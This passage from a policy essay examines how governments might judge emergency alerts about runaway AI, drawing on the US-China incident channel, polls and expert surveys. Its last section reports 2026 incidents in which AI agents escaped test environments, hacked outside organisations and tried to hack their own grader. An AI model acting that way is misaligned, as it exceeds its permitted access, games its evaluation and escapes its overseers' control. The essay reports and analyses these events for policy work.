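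China makes both arguments, depending on the audience. It tells the UN that AI should serve everyone's development and recruits partners on that basis. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, according to Asia Times (2026). Those partners may come to value China's technical advice and be more willing to believe an alert that Beijing supports.

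### Two accounts of one agreement

The agreement that matters most for emergency alerts involves only the United States and China. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table", with no concrete result. More than two years passed before the next talks, a gap that Xiao (2026) complained about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* shortly before it ended.

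Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of their countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is why both governments later promised a "next" exchange in November, although some news reports called it the first.

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the text from China's State Council. The two accounts are almost identical in substance. Both set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and provide for a bilateral communication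 channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

The obvious difference between the two governments' published accounts is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the State Council's text uses "AI" throughout, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, was still calling it AI a month later in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

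The name could cause trouble in an emergency. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole field of AI. A Chinese duty officer might therefore discount a message about a "super intelligence incident", as officials might with any dramatically worded alert, although competent translators would probably explain the term.

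### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has published a definition of an incident, and Stan notes that the fact sheet does not give one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what kind of notice each side would give the other. China's one-page statement on the summit was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

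Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks, spoke instead of alerts about "serious incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described a direct way for each government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

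A provision restricted to a government's own models would cover the imagined case, in which a company in the sender's country lost control of the system. Such a warning is also fairly believable, since a government gains little from admitting that one of its companies has made a dangerous mistake. But the provision might not cover an American warning that a Chinese model had escaped, or the reverse, and a recipient would be more likely to suspect the motive behind that warning.

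The definition could exclude incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a website for Australian Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The event would probably not count as a national security threat, though it might count as a serious incident if officials cared most about a model entering a government's system without being asked. Under either definition, the channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. The EU and the countries of the Global South, including India, would also have to rely on ordinary diplomatic contacts.

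The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Even that wording leaves room for judgment, but a duty officer could apply it. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This could also help with alerts, since engineers who already know each other's data formats would need less time to check a log file.

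Bessent has also suggested that later talks might cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This refers to loss of control more plainly than anything in the president's June order. But the two governments have agreed to a channel before agreeing how to respond to a loss-of-control alert, for which the channel would matter most.

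### Is the channel operating?

The channel apparently has not been set up yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, and no separate date for the November exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. It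 does not mention the channel or any exchange on testing.

The next day Bessent announced a different result, saying the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he called some Chinese models "dangerous". Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding extends the commitment President Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

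The promise covers what armed forces choose to delegate to machines, not a commercial system that escapes its developer. "Human control" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "loss of control". Xi's sentence in the Chinese account could cover a runaway program, but Bessent's could not, even though the two accounts may well describe the same conversation.

The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. In September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on AI safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo did not answer directly but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Kratsios, on the American side, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift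 toward global governance". An agreement limited to warnings may suit both governments, because neither has to concede on who governs AI.

Because the dialogue began within trade negotiations, the first people to handle an alert could be officials who spend most of their time on tariffs and chip restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. If an American request to shut down data centres arrived in the same week, through the same officials, Beijing would have obvious reason to suspect its motive. Technical staff with their own line of communication would be better placed to judge the evidence.

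A government can also refuse a call on a working line. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking. Both sides knew what had happened to the balloon, so disbelief was not the reason for the refusal.

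### Britain's proposal for a compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

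The compact is still a proposal, so no other government has signed it. It comes closer to addressing loss of control than any summit text since Seoul, and the G20 includes most of the relevant governments, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, the EU and the African Union. Incident disclosure could also give alerts a formal basis. But as with the deadlines in the European code, a report could satisfy a disclosure rule and still come too late to help contain the system.

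According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios's objection to global governance would also apply to the compact. Washington might still sign a general statement, since it endorsed the New Delhi declaration and Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgment in command. China has used "under human control" as a slogan for years. Britain could therefore end up with a sentence that everyone accepts because it requires nothing. The provisions on disclosure and independent checks are the most likely to be dropped in negotiation.

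### What a signature is worth

A signature shows that a government was willing to be associated with a statement on the day it signed. This is somewhat informative because governments sometimes refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Other governments can also infer that a ministry has read the statement, consulted its lawyers and found nothing in it that would embarrass the government.

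A government's signature does not show how probable it thinks a catastrophe is. None of the four summit texts contains a probability. The Bletchley signatories named the two areas that worried them most, but said only that there was "potential for" catastrophic harm, not how likely it was. As with the sentences in China's frameworks, sceptical and worried governments could both honestly sign that wording, and diplomats choose such wording for that reason.

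Signing a declaration also doesn't oblige a government to act on an alert. The summit declarations are not legally binding, and none includes rules for how a government should treat another's warning. Binding agreements don't go much further. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, requires a country to warn others if an accident on its territory could send dangerous radiation across a border, but the countries that receive the warning remain free to doubt it. A similar AI treaty would make alerts more frequent and better documented, which would help recipients judge them, but recipients would still decide for themselves how to respond.

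Signatures could still help the sender of an alert. If the imagined data centres were in Indonesia, the sender could point out that an Indonesian minister had accepted in Seoul that AI models might replicate without permission. This would make it awkward for Jakarta to dismiss the alert publicly as science fiction, and it might persuade a hesitant official that taking the alert seriously was already government policy. The signature would not be evidence that a system had escaped. Officials at a cyber agency may never have heard of a statement that another ministry signed in 2024, so quoting the sentence in the alert would help.

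## What publics and experts say in surveys

Polls generally find that people in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries worry most about AI, while people in India, China, Nigeria and much of Southeast Asia worry less. If officials think like their fellow citizens, governments in Asia and Africa would seem more likely to disbelieve an emergency alert. But pollsters have rarely asked about catastrophe outside a few Western countries, and they have hardly ever questioned the officials who would receive an alert.

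### Nervousness about AI products

Press reports often merge nervousness about AI products, concern about AI in general, and belief that AI could wipe out humanity, but a person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A man may be nervous because a scammer cloned his daughter's voice, yet find talk of extinction ridiculous, while a programmer who loves her coding assistant may think its successors could kill everyone.

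Every year since 2022, the polling company Ipsos has asked people whether products and services using AI make them nervous. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports the answers of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, surveyed between 21 March and 4 April 2025. On average, 52% agreed, two points more than in 2024. But 59% agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55%.

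North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous. India changed most sharply, with nervousness rising by 14 points in a year and excitement by only 2. This probably reflects concern about deepfakes more than a sudden fear of losing control of AI. Deepfakes have worried the Indian public for years, and people are likely to think of them when asked about "products and services".

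Ipsos polled again in 2026, in 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were also more likely than others to reject the idea that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental cost. Electricity use has little to do with whether an AI system can escape its operators. These publics seem to be more negative about AI in general, and their answers to a question about any one aspect of it will partly reflect that general attitude.

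### Concern about AI in general

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April, and ran two separate surveys in the United States. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reports median shares of 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited.

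New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the countries at both ends of the scale:

| Country | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| United States | 50% |
| Italy | 50% |
| Australia | 49% |
| Brazil | 48% |
| Greece | 47% |
| Israel | 21% |
| India | 19% |
| South Korea | 16% |

Brazil is in the Global South but is almost as concerned as the United States, while South Korea is rich but is the least concerned of all. Pew's next survey, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. With exceptions this large, though, a country's income is still a poor basis for guessing what its people think.

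The wording of the question matters at least as much. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. So Brazilians were among the most concerned in Pew's survey and among the most optimistic in Public First's. Both results could be accurate, because someone can expect AI to improve Brazil's hospitals and schools over the years and still dislike how much of it is already on their phone.

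The United States and Canada had the highest net share of pessimists in the Public First poll. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Of the broad international polls, this one comes closest to the subject of an emergency alert. Zhang and Johnson give no country figures for the fear of losing control, so it is unclear whether Indonesians and Nigerians shared it with Canadians.

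Western countries also differ in their views of AI. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In each country, between 33% and 40% of people had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI. The rest were typically more negative in the English-speaking countries and slightly more positive in the continental European ones. The pollster Mandate later found a similar gap among nearly 14,000 people. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

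Two newer surveys each covered 37 countries. Gallup, another American pollster, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Western countries also expressed high levels of worry, according to the summary of *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI's models broke out of their controlled environment in July, so Pew's results cannot show whether the breakout changed anyone's mind.

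Pew has asked Americans the same question for years, which makes the U.S. trend unusually reliable. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Most of that increase had happened by 2025.

### Belief that AI could destroy humanity

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought AI would probably become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The second figure is more relevant to an emergency alert. It is also ten points higher, so at least some Americans think people will probably lose control of AI without thinking AI is likely to destroy humanity.

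In October 2026, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported a poll with an even higher figure. This does not show that belief in extinction rose from 53% to nearly 75% in a year, because the later poll was about whether AI could threaten human survival, and people can think that possible without thinking it likely.

In September 2026 Politico, the American news organisation, polled people in several countries about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain called the risk moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, and between 22% and 33% thought it very low or non-existent. The first figure was about two-thirds in the United States, if The Express Tribune's *Majority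 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the same poll.

The highest and lowest of the six countries are only ten points apart, even though other polls find continental Europeans more relaxed than Americans about AI. On Pew's question, the United States and South Korea are 34 points apart. Perhaps Western publics differ in how much they like AI but agree more closely about whether it could kill them. Finding out whether this agreement extends beyond the West would require a poll that included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and China.

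| What pollsters asked about | Pollster and year | Countries | China | India | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness about AI products | Ipsos, 2025 | 30, plus separate data for China | Yes | Yes | South Africa |
| Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | Pew, 2025 | 25 | No | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Whether AI will make society better or worse | Public First, 2026 | 15 | No | Yes | Nigeria, South Africa |
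| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, 2026 | 6 | No | No | None |

Before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned a survey in nine countries that found widespread support for safety testing of powerful AI. All nine were high-income countries, although the summit's guests included India, Kenya and Nigeria.

Poll answers about extinction are hard to turn into probabilities. "Moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Lists of threats also encourage people to agree that each item is worrying. In 2023 YouGov showed Americans nine possible causes of human extinction, and 25% said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine. People can also think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was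 at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

Far fewer people mention AI when they aren't given a list of risks. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked Britons to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In Politico's poll two years later, more than half of Britons called the risk from AI at least moderate. The news had changed by then, but much of the gap is probably because people who don't think of AI on their own will still call it a danger when asked about it.

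Prompted and unprompted answers both matter when an alert arrives. An official who reads "a program is copying itself onto your servers" is responding to a prompt, much like a person answering Politico's poll. A technician who has to explain strange traffic without having seen the alert is more like a person whom Rethink Priorities asked to name causes from memory. The technician may never think of a runaway AI, even if he would agree in a poll that one is possible.

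Stated beliefs may also have little effect on behaviour. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The SmarterArticles post describes people reading that AI might kill everyone and then, within the hour, asking a chatbot to draft an email. People can consistently use chatbots today and fear much stronger systems later, but their behaviour suggests that many hold the belief without acting on it. An official who held it that way might not act on an alert either.

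### Who answers the questions

Much international polling is done online, which leaves out many poor, old or rural people in India, Nigeria and Kenya, so the results there describe the minority who are online. Stanford HAI warns about this when presenting a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than other Nigerians. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, which can't be true of those countries' whole workforces.

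In that survey, differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. The adjustment helps, but it gives more weight to the few rural or less educated people who answered online, and they may differ from their neighbours who never go online. Ipsos has the same problem, and describes its samples in China, India, South Africa and some other countries as more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

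Pew used nationally representative samples. Pew Research Center (2025) drew its US respondents from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and interviewed some of them by telephone. Representative samples are better, but in some countries they include many people who know little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*.

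India's 19% therefore probably doesn't mean that many people there have considered the dangers of AI and dismissed them. Many respondents may have had no opinion until an interviewer asked for one. As with official documents that never mention loss of control, low concern may come from unfamiliarity rather than disbelief. Unfamiliarity does not explain South Korea's low figure, because South Koreans use AI heavily.

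The same words can also mean different things in different places. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that a question that is easy to understand in one country may confuse people in another. In its 2026 World Poll, Gallup is asking about awareness of AI, its use and attitudes towards it in more than 140 countries, which should fill many gaps in the data for Africa and Central Asia. A question on extinction would be difficult to include, because people have to know what AI is before they can judge that risk.

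Fear of the authorities also biases survey answers. In a 2024 article, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested how much it does so in China. When asked directly, more than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers then used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Their average is compared with that of a second group whose list omits the sensitive statement. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%.

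GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, concludes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons. Some Chinese respondents may be reluctant to sound pessimistic because their government has made AI a national priority, though AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party. Nobody knows how much of China's greater optimism this caution explains. It may be only a little, since optimism about AI is also high in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the urban Chinese who answer online surveys have seen living standards and technology improve together for decades.

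Answers about trust in one's own government raise a similar doubt. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country surveyed, although few had heard much about AI. Their answers were probably mostly about the government. In the Ipsos survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54%.

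### Trust in the country that sends the alert

Polls provide more evidence about how people regard possible senders of an alert. Across the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew found that people tend to trust the powers they already like. In Indonesia and South Africa, where views of China are more favourable, more people trusted China than trusted the United States. In 2026 Pew found the same preference in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, according to The News International.

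Distrust of this kind, like suspicion of motive, would lower an alert's likelihood ratio without changing the prior. But the polls concern regulation, and someone who thinks a government is bad at regulating AI can still believe what it reports about its own companies. The polls do suggest that a joint alert from two rival governments would persuade more recipients than an alert from either one.

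### What AI experts say

A government that received an alert would consult its own experts long before it looked at polls. Some experts assign high probabilities to catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's figures and reasons, and then may revise their own.

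The experts' average estimates put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody introduced new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and copying themselves. With practical safeguards, five risks were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things such as democracy, so an AI-related financial crash could qualify without killing anyone. The dangerous capabilities category covers human misuse and accidents as well as systems that act against their operators' wishes, so its 21.5% is not an estimate for loss of control alone. A few very high answers can also pull up an average, and many of the panel's members work on AI risk for a living. They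 describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Open questions give a different impression, because few AI researchers name existential risk in their answers. Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. She thinks most of the researchers see AI as "normal technology".

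The UCL and Delphi results are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL question measures which worry comes first, not how likely respondents think the others are. Fewer than one in ten researchers raised loss of control unprompted, which suggests that a typical AI researcher would not.

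*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool that people control and one that saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Among all respondents, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". This is the belief that matters most for an alert, because a government adviser who held it would find an alert about a system that ignores stop commands very strange.

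Experts' opinions on this point varied with their jobs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about the arguments. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

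Field's sample was small. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme he was in. The answers also predate the OpenAI breakout, which may have changed some minds about the off switch. Still, the study suggests that countries could differ in their response to an alert even if their culture and politics were the same. A country with hundreds of AI engineers but no safety researchers would be more likely to have a sceptic handling the alert.

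In Field's survey of experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. So an adviser who says publicly that the danger is exaggerated may still want an emergency alert investigated.

Experts are generally more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for society. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public, and 84% of experts expected it to improve medical care, compared with 44% of the public. Experts also expect much faster progress than the public does. An expert with these views might readily believe that an AI system could copy itself, yet doubt that it would do much damage.

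Newer surveys suggest that unease among specialists is widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the French insurer AXA's 2026 risk survey, experts ranked AI as their top concern, ahead of climate change. Neither result gives a probability of catastrophe, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses as easily as because of AI escaping human control.

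None of these studies shows whether Chinese, Indian and American experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues report their experts' answers only in aggregate. A Delphi study is also a poor way to find national differences, because the experts see one another's reasoning and tend to move closer together. Field compares professions. Karanam compares academia with industry, and finds that about the same share of each named existential risk, but does not compare countries.

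In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was about 30 years among researchers from Asia and about 74 years among North Americans. The question was about timing rather than danger, and the answers are dated after a decade of progress in AI. But they give little support to the assumption that people in Asia are more sceptical about powerful AI.

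### Do officials think like the public?

In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of treatments from experiments that researchers had run on both elites and ordinary people. A treatment is one detail that the researcher changes between otherwise identical versions of a story, such as whether a foreign leader had kept an earlier promise. Kertzer found that the two groups usually reacted to such changes in similar ways, and that political scientists had overstated the gap between them.

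He also analysed twelve rounds of American foreign policy surveys spanning 43 years. Elites and the public held different attitudes, but much of the difference came from elites' demographics, such as being better educated and more often men, and less of it from their expertise.

If the same holds for AI, one could estimate officials' attitudes from people in their own country who resemble them. Pew found that older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Senior officials are often older, which should make them more concerned than the average citizen, but they are also well educated, mostly male in many countries, and heavy internet users. On balance, they are probably somewhat less concerned than the public. The online samples that misrepresent the publics of India and Nigeria may represent their officials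 fairly well, since officials there also tend to be urban, educated and online.

Kertzer's experiments measure how much new information changes people's views, which depends on something like the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, while the surveys measure the views people started with, which are closer to the prior. The experiments therefore make it more reasonable to use ordinary participants' reactions to a warning to predict how officials might react, but they don't show that a country's officials and citizens start with the same view of runaway AI.

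A rough check is to compare public opinion with what each government has written or signed.

| Country | Public opinion | Government's words on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% more concerned than excited, the joint highest share in Pew's 2025 survey | Missing from the June 2026 executive order |
| China | Among the most excited in the Ipsos survey | Describes AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control |
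| South Korea | 16% more concerned than excited, the lowest share in Pew's 2025 survey | Hosted the summit whose ministers warned of models evading human oversight |
| India | 19% more concerned than excited | One line in a list of risks, and two short passages |
| Britain | 46% say AI's effects are already negative | Prime minister seeks a global agreement that humans must keep control |

The level of worry in government documents matches the level in public polls only in India and Britain. The three mismatches include the two countries that build most of the strongest models. Documents are a weak guide to what officials believe, so the mismatches do not prove that officials disagree with their publics. But polls and documents cannot both be good guides to officials' beliefs, and anyone who uses one to predict that a government would disbelieve an alert should explain why the other points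 to a different conclusion.

Public opinion could still influence a government that does not share it, because most ministers have a sense of which mistake voters would punish. An American official who ignored a true alert would face a public that had already told pollsters it feared such an event. In countries where few people have heard much about AI, voters might be quicker to blame an official who cut off a hospital network because of a foreign warning the public could not understand. That would make acting politically riskier, and so raise the action threshold, without changing anyone's belief about the event.

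The most useful survey would question the duty officers and technical staff of national cyber agencies, who would probably read an alert first. Without needing to mention extinction, pollsters could ask each official to imagine ten urgent messages from a foreign government, each reporting that a runaway AI system was operating on servers in the official's country, and to estimate how many would be true.

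## How governments reacted to the AI warnings of 2026

Nobody has run that survey, but in 2026 governments had to respond to real warnings about AI. In July and August, three American companies admitted that their models had got past other organisations' security. In September, people at one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Officials argued about the forecasts of catastrophe and the companies' reasons for making them, but no government seems to have denied that the break-ins happened.

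### The incidents of July and August

In July, agents running on several OpenAI models got out of a controlled environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger one it was still testing, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, that the attacks had nothing to do with their task, and that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

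Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News said that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which some observers took as a reason to be less alarmed. These observers accepted that the incidents took place and were arguing about what they meant.

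In August, Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a testing environment owned by the British government. Because the model was Chinese and the environment British, this was the closest any incident that summer came to one government reporting that another country's AI system had misbehaved. But Britain was not asking Beijing to do anything, and a model that gets around the limits of a test is very different from one running uncontrolled in someone's data centre.

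Several governments and legislators treated the break-ins as real. Members of the US Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after the OpenAI incident, and Ro Khanna asked Moonshot and two other Chinese companies whether their own kill switches would work. Indian officials classed such events as cyber incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's published answers in mid-September do not mention Kimi K3, but reporters had not asked about it, so the omission is very weak evidence of the ministry's view.

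The July incident would have been hard to deny. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, and Hugging Face could have contradicted it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also published an investigation in August, which Amodei cites. Suppose a company would announce such a break-in half the time when one had happened and 1 time in 1,000 when none had. The likelihood ratio is then 500, which would raise the earlier sceptical recipient's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 5%. An independent investigation with a likelihood ratio of 50 would then raise it to about 71%.

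An emergency alert would have to be sent without most of this evidence. METR's investigation came out weeks after the break-in, but the sender in the imagined case wants the servers shut down within hours.

### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

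The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems much more capable than people. His statement was harder to dismiss as a grudge because he still worked for Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing it.

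In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he thought the July break-in would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

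His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He didn't propose halting model training.

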